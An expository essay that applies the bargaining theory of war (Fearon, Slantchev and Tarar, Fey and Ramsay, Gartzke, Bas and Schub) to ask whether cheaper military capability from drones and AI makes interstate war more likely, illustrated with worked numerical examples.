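# Does Cheaper Military Capability Make War More Likely?

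## Why war is a puzzle, and what cheaper capability can mean

Military capability is a state's ability to attack or defend by force, or to threaten to do either. Drones and artificial intelligence (AI) are making it cheaper in several ways. A government can now send machines where it once sent soldiers, and can buy an accurate long-range weapon for about as much as a car. Scholars of international relations disagree about whether this makes wars between states more likely.

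A government that expects to lose little by fighting has less reason to avoid a fight. Gartzke (2019) concluded in *Blood and robots* that conflict will become more frequent, though less decisive, to the extent that replacing soldiers with machines makes it cheaper. But defenders can buy cheap weapons too. A policy brief from the Brussels research centre CSDS (2026) relays one analyst's advice that the Europeans, Taiwan, South Korea and Japan might do better to invest in cheap, numerous systems such as mines and counter-drone weapons, which "increase the pain of an invasion". RAND's *Do Robots Lure Us to War?* (2026), a dissertation that models major powers confronting each other over a third country, found that lower mobilisation costs could also deter aggression by making American commitments more credible. Drones are the usual example of force without risk. Lin-Greenberg (2022), in *Wargame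 of Drones*, described an emerging consensus that they make leaders readier to start a conflict, and argued that they also help to keep it from escalating.

Weighing these arguments requires an explanation of why states fight at all. Most of the field now uses the bargaining theory of war, which treats a war as a failed negotiation. Lake and Wan (2025) report in *Paradigm Shift* that this theory has displaced the older view in widely used textbooks, and Johnson (2026) explained it to military readers in *How Is Going to War Like Buying a Car?* using the example of haggling over a used car.

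### Fearon's puzzle

Lake and Wan point out that most pairs of states never fight each other, including some with real conflicts of interest, so a motive alone cannot explain a war. The older view explained wars almost entirely by motive. On that view, Germany fought in 1914 because it wanted status and empire, and Saddam Hussein fought because he wanted territory and prestige.

*Rationalist Explanations for War* (Fearon 1995) starts from the fact that wars keep happening even though both sides lose lives and money in them. A war ends with some division of whatever the two sides were fighting over. If they had agreed on that division beforehand, both would have avoided those losses. An expected gain therefore does not explain a war, even when a government is right to expect one, because it would have gained more from the same result without fighting. The absence of a world government does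 not explain war either, because it leaves states free to fight but gives them no reason to prefer fighting to an agreement.

Fearon's model has two states, A and B, that dispute something with a total value of 1, such as a stretch of territory. Under a peaceful division A gets a share x and B gets 1 − x. If they fight, A wins with probability p, its relative power, and the winner takes everything. Fighting costs A an amount c(A) and B an amount c(B), whoever wins. The expected value of war is then:

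- for A, p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0 − c(A), which is p − c(A)
- for B, 1 − p − c(B)

A prefers a peaceful division to war whenever x is more than p − c(A). B prefers it whenever 1 − x is more than 1 − p − c(B), which means x is less than p + c(B). Both sides prefer any division between those two limits to war. Fearon calls this set of divisions the bargaining range. Its width is c(A) + c(B), the combined costs of war, or C for short.

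Suppose A and B are disputing a prize worth 1. A would win a war with probability 0.6, and war would inflict losses worth 0.1 on each side. War is then worth 0.5 to A and 0.3 to B, a total of 0.8, because fighting would destroy the other 0.2. Any division that gives A between 0.5 and 0.7 leaves both better off than war. For example, a split of 0.6 to 0.4 gives each side 0.1 more than it could expect from fighting.

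The costs in this model are shares of the prize. A war that would cost a state $10 billion counts as 0.1 when the disputed territory is worth $100 billion and as 0.05 when it is worth $200 billion, so war gets cheaper in Fearon's sense when the fighting itself costs less or when the prize is worth more. A shift in relative power moves the range of acceptable deals without changing its width. If A's chance of winning rises from 0.6 to 0.8, the range moves from 0.5–0.7 to 0.7–0.9. B may have to concede more, but there is as much room for a deal as before. Lake and Wan make the general point that power affects who gains more from a settlement but not the probability of war.

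The result depends on three assumptions, none of which Fearon considers very strong. First, both governments know that there is one true probability of victory, even if they estimate it differently. Second, neither likes gambling, so neither would give up a certain half of the prize for an even chance of all or nothing (Fearon allows that Hitler may have been an exception). Third, the prize can be divided finely enough that some split falls inside the range. If both governments actively dislike risk, the range is wider than C and exists even when war costs nothing.

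If each side's cost of war falls from 0.1 to 0.01, the range of deals that both prefer to fighting shrinks from 0.5–0.7 to 0.59–0.61. The range is a tenth as wide, but it still exists, so two governments that agree on the odds and can rely on each other to keep a deal have no reason to fight, however cheap fighting becomes. Fearon reaches the same result when costs fall only for whoever attacks. The range narrows, but the two sides can still trust each other to keep a bargain inside it.

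Cheaper war does narrow the range of settlements that both sides prefer to fighting. Suppose A currently holds 0.52 of the territory. At the old costs, 0.52 lies inside the range, so both sides accept it. At the new costs, A can expect 0.59 from fighting, so B must hand over about 0.07 to keep the peace. A fall in costs can therefore reopen a dispute over a border that both sides had treated as settled. Fearon also suspects that a narrow range aggravates other causes of war, because an issue that is hard to divide is less likely to have a division that fits within the range, and hidden information may be harder to overcome.

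### How bargaining fails

If a better deal exists, something must keep governments from finding it or from trusting it. Fearon argues that they fail to find it because each government has private information about its own strength and willingness to fight, and a motive to misrepresent that information.

In the same example, A now makes a demand that B can either accept or fight over. Both sides know the odds of victory, but A cannot tell whether war would cost B 0.1 or 0.25, and thinks the two equally likely. B will accept a demand for 0.7 in either case, but will accept a demand for 0.85 only if its costs are high. When war costs A 0.1, demanding 0.85 is worth (0.5 × 0.85) + (0.5 × 0.5) = 0.675 to A, which is less than 0.7, so A makes the safe demand. When war costs A only 0.02, demanding 0.85 is worth (0.5 × 0.85) + (0.5 × 0.58) = 0.715, so A makes the larger demand and accepts an even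 chance of war. Fearon proves more generally that if A is unsure of B's costs, then under broad conditions A's best demand carries some risk of war once A's own costs are small enough.

B could tell A its costs, but it would say they were low whether or not that was true, and A knows this. In July 1914 the Russian foreign minister warned the German ambassador that Russia would not tolerate military measures against Serbia. Germany's foreign secretary had already predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg", and the warning had little effect in Berlin. Governments also hide their strength, for instance to protect a surprise attack, which can leave two sides with conflicting estimates of who would win.

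A deal that both sides can see may still fail because one of them will later be able, and tempted, to break it. This is called the commitment problem. In 1939 Stalin demanded some small islands in the Gulf of Finland, which he seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finns refused, largely because they believed he would use the stronger position to press for more, and no promise of his could rule that out. The Winter War followed. Fearon says only that Stalin's inability to bind himself may have led or contributed to the war, and the case supports little more than that. The commitment problem also explains preventive war, which a state starts now to avoid facing a stronger opponent later.

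Fearon considers one more possible explanation for war, a prize that nobody can divide, and largely sets it aside. The quarrel that led to the Franco-Prussian War was over which prince should take the Spanish throne, and only one could have it. But in principle states can take turns, or compensate each other with concessions elsewhere or with money, as the United States did when it bought Louisiana and Alaska. Fearon attributes the fact that nobody proposed alternating Spanish kings to convention and domestic politics. Jackson and Morelli (2009), in *The Reasons for Wars*, report a further argument from the political scientist Robert Powell, that two states could settle an indivisible issue by drawing lots with the same odds as the war and so avoid the losses from fighting. The loser might refuse to honour the draw, however, which is again a commitment problem. Lake and Wan are a little less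 dismissive, and allow that religious or nationalist attachments may make some territory indivisible in practice.

### Four meanings of cheaper capability

"Cheaper capability" can refer to four different changes, with different effects on the bargaining range. Each case below starts from the same example, in which A wins with probability 0.6, war costs each side 0.1, and the range runs from 0.5 to 0.7.

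| What becomes cheaper | Example of the change | New bargaining range |
|---|---|---|
| Fighting | War costs each side 0.02 instead of 0.1 | 0.58 to 0.62 |
| Arming | Both sides keep the same forces for less money | 0.5 to 0.7 (no change) |
| Matching a stronger state | B's chance of winning rises from 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.4 to 0.6 |
| Inflicting damage | B can make war cost A 0.3 instead of 0.1 | 0.3 to 0.7 |

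Fighting gets cheaper when a war takes fewer lives and less money. People who worry about robots usually have this change in mind. Gartzke doubts that it would last, because an opponent that cannot reach soldiers will look for other targets, especially civilians.

Arming is a separate expense, which a state pays in peacetime whether or not it ever uses its forces. The basic model leaves out this expense because it takes each side's forces as given. Cheaper arming can still matter by changing the forces states choose to build and the burden of staying armed.

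Cheap weapons may also help weaker states catch up with stronger ones. In *First Ukraine, Now Iran*, Horowitz and Kahn (2026) argue that what they call "precise mass", the use of cheap, accurate drones in large numbers, gives less powerful states such as Iran and Ukraine new options. In the table, B's gain shifts the range in B's favour without changing its width. The danger is that the existing division may now fall outside that range. If A holds 0.65, B was content with that at the old odds but would now rather fight.

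The 2026 war between Iran and the United States and Israel offers some figures for the cost of inflicting damage. Iran's Shahed-136, a one-way drone that explodes on its target, costs between $20,000 and $50,000, while a Patriot interceptor costs about $4 million. By 2 March, shortly after the war began, the United Arab Emirates had reported 689 Iranian drones. At $35,000 apiece, those would cost about $24 million, the price of six Patriot interceptors. Horowitz and Kahn note that defenders can often shoot down up to 80 percent of a barrage, but doing so costs them more than it costs the attacker and uses up limited stocks.

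A weapon of this kind raises the opponent's costs of war, which widens the range to the benefit of the side that has it. If B is a defender that can badly hurt any invader, A will accept a share as low as 0.3 rather than fight, which is the reasoning behind the advice that CSDS relays. If A has the drones instead and can raise B's costs to 0.3, the range runs from 0.5 to 0.9, and A can demand more than before without provoking a war.

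One weapon can bring about all of these changes together. The Shahed lets Iran arm cheaply, strike without risking pilots, narrow the gap with richer enemies and impose costs on them. Lindsay (2024), in *The More Dismal Science*, makes a similar point about military AI, which can affect all four components of the simplest bargaining model: the power to win, the costs of war, the demands that states make, and uncertainty about any of these.

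If AI makes a military stronger and everyone knows it, opponents should concede more, making war less likely and coercion more rewarding. But many military uses of AI depend on stealth and surprise, and a government that reveals such a capability to impress an opponent also helps the opponent counter it. A military may therefore grow stronger while its opponents remain uncertain of its strength, which makes miscalculation more likely. AI's effect on the costs of war is also ambiguous. Machines spare a state's own people, which narrows the bargaining range, but they also destroy enemy forces efficiently, which widens it. A state that sends only machines may also look irresolute, because its opponent cannot tell whether it chose them because they work best or because it is unwilling to risk lives. Lindsay does not expect such wars to be cheap anyway, and cites Ukraine, where both sides have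 used drones in a war of attrition. AI also gives states more to quarrel over, such as chips, data and skilled people. The chipmaker TSMC might make Taiwan matter more to the United States, and in Fearon's terms, higher stakes lower the relative cost of war.

Lindsay concludes that the effect of AI on national security is indeterminate. His essay is a short theoretical response written for a conference of economists, and he calls two of its working assumptions suspect: that better automation produces better fighting, and that states bargain rationally. The essay is a strong argument against any flat prediction that AI will bring war or peace, but it doesn't rule out narrower predictions. For a particular weapon, if we have some idea whose costs or odds of winning it changes, the model does give a definite answer about the bargaining range.

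### What the model leaves out

Lake and Wan say the theory's major challenge is doubt about whether leaders are rational. Fearon also knowingly treats each state as a single person. He thought it very important in practice that leaders may enjoy the benefits of a war while soldiers and citizens suffer the losses, but he left the matter aside. Jackson and Morelli take it up and argue that a leader whose interests differ from the country's may go to war even when an enforceable deal is available. Suppose A's leader expects so much glory that war is worth a net 0.15 to him on top of the odds, whereas his country would lose 0.1 by fighting. He will accept no less than 0.75 and B will give up no more than 0.7, so there is no longer a deal that both would accept.

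Machines could make this worse. Gartzke argues that a government whose own soldiers are safe has less need to win political support before it uses force. The evidence for this is limited. RAND found that robotic technology had no significant effect on Russian public support for a hypothetical military intervention, and that moral arguments could influence that support most. Domestic politics can also favour peace. Gallop (2016) notes that in models with more than two players, adding a domestic actor generally helps a state reveal its resolve and avoid war.

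A third state is a more serious complication. RAND lists better prospects of success among the ways in which autonomous weapons may raise the likelihood of war, whereas in Fearon's two-state model better odds only move the range of settlements that both states prefer to war. Jackson and Morelli imagine three countries of equal strength and wealth, any two of which could easily defeat the third. Under any division of the total, at least one country has a third or more, and the other two can gain by defeating it and sharing what it had. Some pair therefore has a reason to fight even if all three agree on the odds and the prize is perfectly divisible. If they start from equal thirds, each attacker ends up with a half, a gain of one sixth before the cost of the war. The cost of fighting then directly determines whether the war is worth starting, which it is if each attacker's cost is less than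 one sixth of the total.

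## Disagreement about relative power

In Fearon's basic model, both governments know the odds of victory. The historian Geoffrey Blainey argued in *The Causes of War* that governments usually disagree about those odds before a real war. In his account, a diplomatic crisis leads to war when the two sides' "conflicting estimates of their bargaining power" prevent them from resolving it. Slantchev and Tarar, in *Mutual Optimism as a Rationalist Explanation of War* (2011), count this among the most widely accepted explanations of war.

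### Conflicting estimates and shared ignorance

A government will not accept a settlement worth less than what it expects to gain by fighting. That expectation depends on the relative strength of the armies and on guesses about what the war would cost, how long it would last, which allies would join in, and how long the economy and the population could sustain it. If both governments expect to do well, which scholars call mutual optimism, each may hold out for more than the other will give.

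Suppose war would do each side damage worth 0.15 of the prize, so that C is 0.3. A puts its chance of winning at 0.75, and B puts its own at 0.6. A then holds out for at least 0.6 of the prize and B for at least 0.45, which together exceed the whole prize. If A put its chance at 0.65 instead, it would settle for 0.5, and the two could reach a deal even though their estimates still conflict. The bargaining range disappears only when the two estimates add up to more than 1 + C. Fey and Ramsay (2007) point out in *Mutual Optimism and War* that this doesn't require both sides to expect victory. If A puts its chance at 0.9 and B puts its own at 0.45, no deal is acceptable to both, although B thinks it would probably lose.

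Two governments can both be unsure who would win a war without disagreeing about the odds. Suppose A has a new missile that nobody has tested. If it works, A would win with probability 0.8, and if it fails, with probability 0.4. Both governments think the two cases equally likely, so both put A's chances at 0.6. War is then worth 0.45 to A and 0.25 to B, and both prefer any division that gives A between 0.45 and 0.75, assuming, as before, that neither likes gambling. That range is as wide as it would be if both knew that the true figure was 0.6. The difficulty begins when A tests the missile in secret and B doesn't learn the result, because only A then knows whether its chances are 0.8 or 0.4.

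### Offers to an opponent of unknown strength

Conflicting estimates explain why two governments might reject each other's terms, but not why they fight when a better offer might still prevent war. Slantchev and Tarar explain this with the same trade-off between risk and better terms that led A to gamble on B's costs in Fearon's model, except that A is now unsure of B's strength.

In their model A makes one offer, and B either accepts it or fights. B knows its own strength. A knows only that B's chance of winning is either high, ph, or low, pw, and it believes that B is strong with probability q. A generous offer, worth ph minus B's cost of war, satisfies B in either case. A low offer, worth pw minus B's cost, satisfies only a weak B. The low offer saves A the amount ph − pw if B is weak. If B is strong, the low offer leads to war, which leaves A worse off by C than the generous offer would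 have. A therefore makes the low offer when (1 − q) × (ph − pw) is at least q × C, which is the same as

q ≤ (ph − pw) / (ph − pw + C).

If the costs of war are again 0.15 for each side, and B would win with probability 0.6 if strong and 0.3 if weak, the threshold is 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.3), or one half. A prefers the low offer when it thinks the chance that B is strong is below that threshold. If A puts the chance at 40 percent, the generous offer leaves it with 0.55. The low offer leaves it with 0.85 if B is weak and accepts, and 0.25 if B is strong and fights, an average of (0.6 × 0.85) + (0.4 × 0.25) = 0.61. A therefore makes the low offer and accepts a 40 percent chance of war. If A puts the chance that B is strong at 60 percent, the low offer is worth only 0.49, so A makes the generous one.

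Real governments rarely face just two possibilities. Suppose instead that B's chance of winning could lie anywhere within a band of width w, and that A thinks every value in the band equally likely. Whatever share A offers, there is now a cut-off strength. Any B weaker than the cut-off accepts, and any B stronger than that fights. Let t be the distance from the bottom of the band to the cut-off, so that B accepts with probability t/w. If A raises its offer by a tiny amount d, two things happen:

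- A gives away d more in every case where B would have accepted anyway, an expected loss of d × t/w.
- A also satisfies opponents just above the old cut-off, who make up d/w of the possibilities. Each of them now gets exactly what it expected from fighting, so A keeps the whole saving from avoiding the war, which is C. The expected gain is C × d/w.

The gain is larger than the loss as long as t is smaller than C. A therefore keeps raising its offer until t equals C or until every possible opponent would accept. Beyond that point, better terms cost more than they save. The opponents who still refuse occupy the remaining w − C of the band, so

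chance of war = 1 − C/w if w is greater than C, and 0 otherwise.

The table applies this to costs of 0.15 each, with B's chance of winning centred on one half.

| B's chance of winning, as A sees it | w | Share A offers B | Who refuses | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 to 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.45 | Nobody | 0 |
| 0.35 to 0.65 | 0.3 | 0.50 | Nobody | 0 |
| 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.45 | B with a chance above 0.6 | 25% |
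| 0.2 to 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.35 | B with a chance above 0.5 | 50% |

B's average strength is the same in every row. A's offer falls from 0.50 to 0.35 as w grows from 0.3 to 0.6, because satisfying the strongest possible opponent would require A to concede too much. The risk of war depends only on the ratio of C to w, so a given amount of uncertainty is more dangerous when C is small. Uncertainty narrower than C creates no risk. *Mutual Optimism in the Bargaining Model of War* (Fey and Ramsay 2016) gives a more general condition for a peaceful offer in a model of this kind. When B's possible strengths are evenly spread, that condition also requires w to be no greater than C.

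The formula depends on several strong assumptions. A's belief about the band must be accurate, or its offers would be too generous or too small. The formula also assumes that only B has private information, that both sides know the costs, and that B can't prove how strong it is. Finally, it assumes that A is indifferent to risk. With w at 0.4, the offer that carries a 25 percent chance of war is worth 0.4625 to A and the completely safe offer is worth 0.45, so even a modest dislike of risk would push A towards the safe offer.

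The strongest assumption is that A makes a single offer and that refusal means war. Slantchev and Tarar acknowledge a result by Bahar Leventoğlu and Tarar that the same uncertainty does not always lead to a risky offer when both sides have some bargaining power. The formula is therefore best taken as a guide to what raises and lowers the danger, because its percentages are specific to one way of bargaining.

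Slantchev and Tarar describe two other ways optimism can lead to war. A government that thinks its opponent is overconfident may try to correct the mistake by making a threat or mobilising, but this is convincing only if it carries a real danger of war. A government may also prepare too little because it expects a weak opponent, and then fail to deter one that is strong.

### Whether two rational governments can both be optimistic

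Fey and Ramsay argued in 2007 that rational governments could not go to war through mutual optimism. They illustrated this with a game of dice. Alice and Bob each roll a die and look only at their own. If both agree to play, the higher number wins and each pays a small fee. Suppose each plans to play only with a good roll, a 4, 5 or 6. If Bob agrees to play, Alice can infer that he has at least a 4, so her own 4 could only tie or lose. Both should therefore refuse to play with a 4, but then a 5 can't win either. That leaves only sixes, and two players with sixes would tie and lose the fee, so neither ever agrees to play.

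Their proof applies the same idea to war. Suppose both countries choose to fight in some circumstances. Both can see that war is coming, so both know they are in one of those circumstances. Averaged over all of them, each country's chance of winning must be at least its share under a peaceful settlement plus its cost of war, or it would have settled. The two countries' chances of winning add up to 1, and so do their shares of the settlement. If C is their combined cost of war, adding the two conditions means that 1 must be at least 1 + C, which is impossible if war costs anything.

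The proof assumes that both countries start with the same beliefs and differ only in what they have since learned. It still holds if leaders sometimes ignore unwelcome news or fail to notice things, but it can fail if they start with different beliefs, as they might when their optimism comes from bias. The proof also assumes that war happens only if both countries stand firm, and that either country can choose a settlement whose terms don't depend on how the two have behaved. Slantchev and Tarar challenge these last two assumptions.

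Slantchev and Tarar object that this model lets one country impose peace on another that would rather fight. In their example, each side has an even chance of winning a prize worth 1 and loses the equivalent of 0.25 by fighting, so war is worth 0.25 to each. The available settlement gives one side 0.8 and the other 0.2. The second side would do better by fighting, but if it stands firm, the first side chooses to negotiate and the second gets only 0.2. Neither side is uncertain about anything. The model produces peace because it gives the dissatisfied side no way to start a war, so the result is not evidence about the effects of optimism.

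The objection seems right for real crises. A person who doesn't like a bet can decline it and keep his money, and the economic theorems on which Fey and Ramsay built concern trades of that kind. But a country that doesn't want a war can avoid one only by offering terms that its opponent prefers to fighting. Fey and Ramsay wrote in 2007 that they had chosen their premises to separate mutual optimism from other causes of war, not because every crisis satisfies them. In *Mutual Optimism and Choosing to Fight* (2011), they call the earlier model a "thought experiment".

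The two pairs of scholars also disagree about how much a country can learn from its opponent's willingness to fight. In the dice game, Bob's agreement to play is good evidence that he has a high number, because he has no reason to play with a low one. Slantchev and Tarar argue that willingness to fight is much weaker evidence in a crisis, because weak countries have the motive to bluff that Fearon described. Unlike a gambler hiding a good hand, a strong country wants to reveal its strength, but often can't.

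Debs (2020), in *Mutual Optimism and War, and the Strategic Tensions of the July Crisis*, adds that even a sincere willingness to fight may be poor evidence of strength. A government may expect to lose and still prefer war because it cares a great deal about the issue. It may also talk of a quick victory even if it doubts one, since confidence motivates troops and protects a leader's honour. Debs applies this to July 1914, when Russia's general mobilisation made a European war certain, yet both its French allies and its German enemies celebrated the news. In Debs's account, Russian officials "arguably" lacked confidence in victory but were highly resolved, and French and German leaders welcomed the mobilisation because it justified their own plans to attack. If so, the mobilisation gave Germany no reason to raise its estimate of the Russian army's strength. However, leaders' private beliefs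 are hard to establish from the record, because they had reasons to sound confident during the crisis.

Another disagreement concerns the last moments before a war. When B refuses a low offer in the two-strength model, A learns that B is strong and would now like to make the generous offer, but A can't make a second offer under the model's rules. Fey and Ramsay conclude that the rules cause such a war, not optimism, because A is no longer optimistic when the war begins. They argue that if the two countries had a hotline, one of them would use it.

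Slantchev and Tarar answer with an example in which A can still be optimistic after B refuses an offer. B may be weak, moderately strong or very strong, with a chance of winning of one quarter, one half or three quarters respectively. War reduces each side's payoff by 0.1. Suppose A thinks B is very strong with probability 0.2 and moderately strong with probability one third. A begins with the lowest offer. If B refuses, A knows that B isn't weak, but raises its estimate of the probability that B is very strong to only 0.375. If A could make another offer, it would make the middle one, which a very strong B would also refuse.

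They also work out what would happen if A, which is content with the existing division, could always reopen the talks. B is not content, but it could never start a war, so A would have no reason to concede anything. The existing division would last forever, even if both knew that B would do better by fighting. Unless there is some point at which talking stops and fighting starts, neither side is under pressure to make a reasonable offer. Assuming such a point exists seems to describe crises better, since armies mobilise and deadlines pass. But it also means that hidden strength causes war only when something else stops the two sides from learning in time, such as a deadline, a bluff or an offer that nobody can improve.

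### War without mutual optimism

Slantchev and Tarar go further and say that in their two-strength model war occurs if and only if both sides are optimistic. They call A optimistic when it thinks a strong opponent is unlikely enough to justify a low offer, and B optimistic when it is strong. Fey and Ramsay (2016) object that this is close to true by definition, because the threshold for A's optimism is the point at which A starts to take risks. They also point out that greater optimism can make war less likely. Once A is making low offers, the chance of war is q, the probability that B is strong, so if A becomes more confident that B is weak, and is right to be, the chance of war falls.

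Fey and Ramsay (2019) think mutual optimism requires private information on both sides. *Reasoning about War with Uncertainty about Victory* examines what happens when either country can start a war on its own. One example is an unproven weapon, such as poison gas in the First World War or drones in the early 1990s. Each country may be able to attack with the weapon, defend against it, or do neither. Each knows its own abilities and thinks the three possibilities for its opponent are equally likely. The table gives a country's chance of winning.

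| The country can | Opponent can attack | Opponent can defend | Opponent can do neither | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.57 |
| Defend | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.57 |
| Do neither | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.37 |

Peace gives each country half of the prize, and war reduces each country's payoff by 0.05. Countries that can attack or defend are optimistic, because they expect slightly more than half of the prize from a war. Yet only those that can attack with the weapon choose to fight. A country that can only defend has an advantage only over an opponent that can attack, and that opponent will start the war anyway. The defender's decision matters only when its opponent holds back, and then its chances are even, so starting a war would lower its expected payoff by 0.05. Two defenders therefore stay at peace although both are optimistic. A country that can attack goes to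 war with one that can do neither, even though the weaker country knows it is likely to lose.

War is possible even when both countries expect it to be worse than peace. In another example, a third of countries have a hidden weakness. A sound country beats a weak one with probability 0.65, and two sound countries are evenly matched. If fighting reduces each side's payoff by 0.1, even a sound country expects only 0.55 − 0.1 = 0.45 from war, which is less than the half it already has, so it is quite possible that nobody fights. But suppose each sound country expects other sound countries to attack. Then an opponent that holds back must be weak, and war against a weak opponent is worth 0.65 − 0.1 = 0.55, so it makes sense for a sound country to attack as well. Two sound countries can therefore end up at war with each other.

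In 2011 Fey and Ramsay compared this to an office that two students share. Both may be there when the light is on, but one is enough to turn it on. Their more general result is that if there is any chance that one of the countries is optimistic, there is some chance of war, whatever the other believes. The comparison is limited because nobody in these examples can change the terms of peace. A country that knew it had a 10 percent chance of winning would normally offer concessions to avoid an attack.

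The 2016 paper allows offers, and one of its results bears on the 1 − C/w formula. If both sides have private information about their strength, there is always some chance of war unless even the strongest possible B would rather hand over everything than fight. A range with no risk of war, like the one where w is smaller than C, therefore exists only when only one side is uncertain about the other's strength. This is because, when both are uncertain, a strong A wants to show its strength by demanding more. A slightly weaker A has an incentive to imitate it, and some opponents refuse the resulting demands even though they are not particularly optimistic. The result assumes that B takes an unexpectedly large demand to come from the strongest kind of A, which is a common assumption in such models but not the only reasonable one.

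How much this matters depends on how much private information A has. When Fey and Ramsay add a very small amount of private information on A's side to the two-strength model, a weak B sometimes fights too, but the probability of this approaches zero as the amount of A's private information does. The one-sided formula is thus a fair approximation when one country's forces are well known and the other's are not. When both countries have serious military secrets, the formula probably underestimates the risk of war.

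The argument about mutual optimism is mostly about what the term should mean. Both pairs of scholars accept that private information about strength can cause war, and Fey and Ramsay said in 2007 that they were not denying it. When judging a new weapon, it is more useful to ask how much it adds to one government's uncertainty about another's strength, relative to the losses a war would cause, than to ask whether both governments feel confident.

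### Why individual wars are hard to predict

Gartzke (1999) argues in *War Is in the Error Term* that if wars result from what governments don't know about each other, they should also be hard for anyone else to foresee. Anything both governments can observe, such as the size of an army, affects the terms they offer and accept. Wars result from a government's mistakes about an opponent's strength or resolve, and if it could have predicted those mistakes, it would have changed its offer. Gartzke compares the government to an archer who has allowed for the wind and everything else he can see. His arrows land around the target, but where each one lands depends on things he couldn't allow for.

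Gartzke thinks researchers can still identify the many pairs of countries that have no means of fighting each other or nothing to fight about, and may become good at predicting crises. They can also study the conditions that help governments communicate credibly and so avoid war. But he thinks they will do little better than chance at predicting which crises end in war, and that explaining a particular war is like explaining why a coin came up heads. He applies this argument to wars that result from uncertainty, which he considers the main kind. He treats wars over commitment problems as relatively rare, but acknowledges that he is only asserting this.

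The comparison with a coin is too strong. In Gartzke's example, two states dispute $100 and each has an even chance of winning it in a war. War would cost A $20, and A doesn't know what it would cost B. Gartzke says A does best by making an offer aimed at the average opponent, which makes war and peace equally likely, but a more generous offer can be better for A. Suppose B's cost is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $50. Offering B $25, the amount aimed at the average opponent, gives A $52.50 on average. Offering $35 gives A $54.50 on average, and the chance of war falls to 30 percent because only opponents with costs below $15 refuse.

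The chance of war in such models can thus be well above or below one half, and it depends on things that an outsider could sometimes estimate. An analyst who knew C and w could say that one crisis had a 25 percent chance of ending in war and another a 50 percent chance. A weaker version of Gartzke's point still holds, because the analyst couldn't say which of several crises with a 25 percent chance of war would lead to it. That depends on strength that A itself couldn't see. So a single war, or a single crisis that ended peacefully, is poor evidence for or against any claim about what makes war more likely, and testing such a claim takes many cases.

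### Secret alliances as hidden strength

To test the theory over many cases, researchers have to measure what each government believed about its chances at the time, which they usually can't do. They are tempted to infer optimism from the fact that a war took place, which makes the theory impossible to refute. Muhammet Bas and Robert Schub avoided this problem in *Mutual Optimism as a Cause of Conflict* (2016) by using secret alliances, which historians now know about but opponents at the time did not. A government with a secret ally has good reason to be more confident than its opponent expects.

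*Causes of War*, Chicago Policy Review's summary of the article, describes how the researchers calculated each side's own estimate of its chances in a war. They took each country's strength from a standard index of national capabilities and added the strength of its allies, including the secret ones. They then estimated what the opponent would have believed, which included the allies it knew about and a guess at any it didn't. As a simplified example, suppose A and B each have a strength of 10 and B has a secret ally with a strength of 5. If A makes no allowance for hidden allies, it puts its chances at 10/20, or 0.5. B puts its own at 15/25, or 0.6, so the estimates add up to 1.1. The sum can also be less than 1, when both governments allow for secret allies that the other doesn't have.

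Bas and Schub compared these sums with records of when countries began militarised disputes. They controlled for the balance of power between the two countries, how close they were to each other, their types of government and their existing alliances. Mutual optimism raised the likelihood of conflict from 2.7 to 4.3 percent. When they used the sum itself, an increase from 0.8 to 1.3 raised the likelihood from 2.6 to 3.1 percent.

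Both results are in the direction Blainey's thesis predicts, but their size is harder to interpret. The first is a relative increase of more than half, while the second is only half a percentage point for a very large change in beliefs. In the bargaining model with C at 0.2, a sum of 0.8 leaves plenty of room for a deal and a sum of 1.3 leaves none, so a change from 0.8 to 1.3 should matter far more between two countries in a serious dispute. But most pairs of countries have little to fight over in most years, which would lower the estimated effect. Errors in the data probably lower it too. The data omit secret alliances that remain unknown and public alliances with secret provisions, so the *Chicago Policy Review* suggests that the true effect may be larger.

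Bas and Schub's study is also limited because it covers militarised disputes, which include threats and shows of force and seldom become wars. It is therefore better evidence about how confrontations begin than about how they turn into wars. Their historical example is the Bosnian crisis of 1908–09. They argue that Austria-Hungary and Serbia had different expectations about whether Germany would get involved, and that this made the crisis worse, but it ended without a war between the two countries.

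Governments also choose whether to keep an alliance secret, and their reasons may themselves be connected with conflict. An alliance can't deter an enemy who doesn't know about it, but *The logic of secret alliances* (2025) argues that a public alliance also reveals how its members' interests are aligned, which they may prefer to conceal. A country that wants to hide this might be more likely to get into a dispute even if its secret ally had no effect on its confidence. Comparing countries with and without secret allies therefore can't fully separate the effect of having a secret ally from the effect of the reasons for secrecy.

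## When fighting becomes cheaper

People who worry about military robots often argue that a government will fight more readily when it can send machines instead of soldiers. The bargaining model supports this argument if the government is unsure how strong its opponent is. In the one-offer model, the chance of war is 1 − C/w, where C is the two sides' combined costs of fighting and w is the width of A's uncertainty about B's chance of winning. When w is 0.4 and C is 0.3, the chance of war is 25 percent. If machines halve both sides' costs, C falls to 0.15 and the chance of war rises to 62.5 percent.

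War becomes more likely because A offers B less of the prize, 0.375 instead of 0.45. B now refuses if its chance of winning is above 0.45, whereas before it refused only if that chance was above 0.6. A makes the lower offer because it still gains as much from doing so if B accepts, but now loses less if B refuses.

| Width of A's uncertainty (w) | Chance of war when C is 0.3 | When C is 0.15 | When C is 0.05 |
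|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.2 | 0 | 25% | 75% |
| 0.4 | 25% | 62.5% | 87.5% |

If A has a good idea of B's strength, halving the costs of fighting may not change the risk of war, as in the top row. But if those costs fell almost to zero, even A's small remaining uncertainty would make war a danger.

Total damage can fall even when wars become more frequent, because each war does less damage. The average loss per crisis is C multiplied by the chance of war. With w at 0.4, lowering C from 0.3 to 0.15 raises the average loss from 0.075 to about 0.094, but lowering C further to 0.05 reduces it to about 0.044.

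### Whose costs fall

These calculations assume that machines make war cheaper for everyone, but a weapon that spares its owner's soldiers may also do more harm to the enemy. Suppose new machines cut A's cost of war from 0.15 to 0.05. If B's cost stays at 0.15, C falls to 0.2 and, with w at 0.4, the chance of war rises from 25 to 50 percent. If the machines also raise B's cost to 0.35, C rises to 0.4 and the chance of war falls to zero. A then offers B 0.35, compared with 0.45 at the old costs, and even the strongest possible B accepts. War becomes less likely whenever the machines add more to B's cost than they take off A's, but B ends up with a smaller share.

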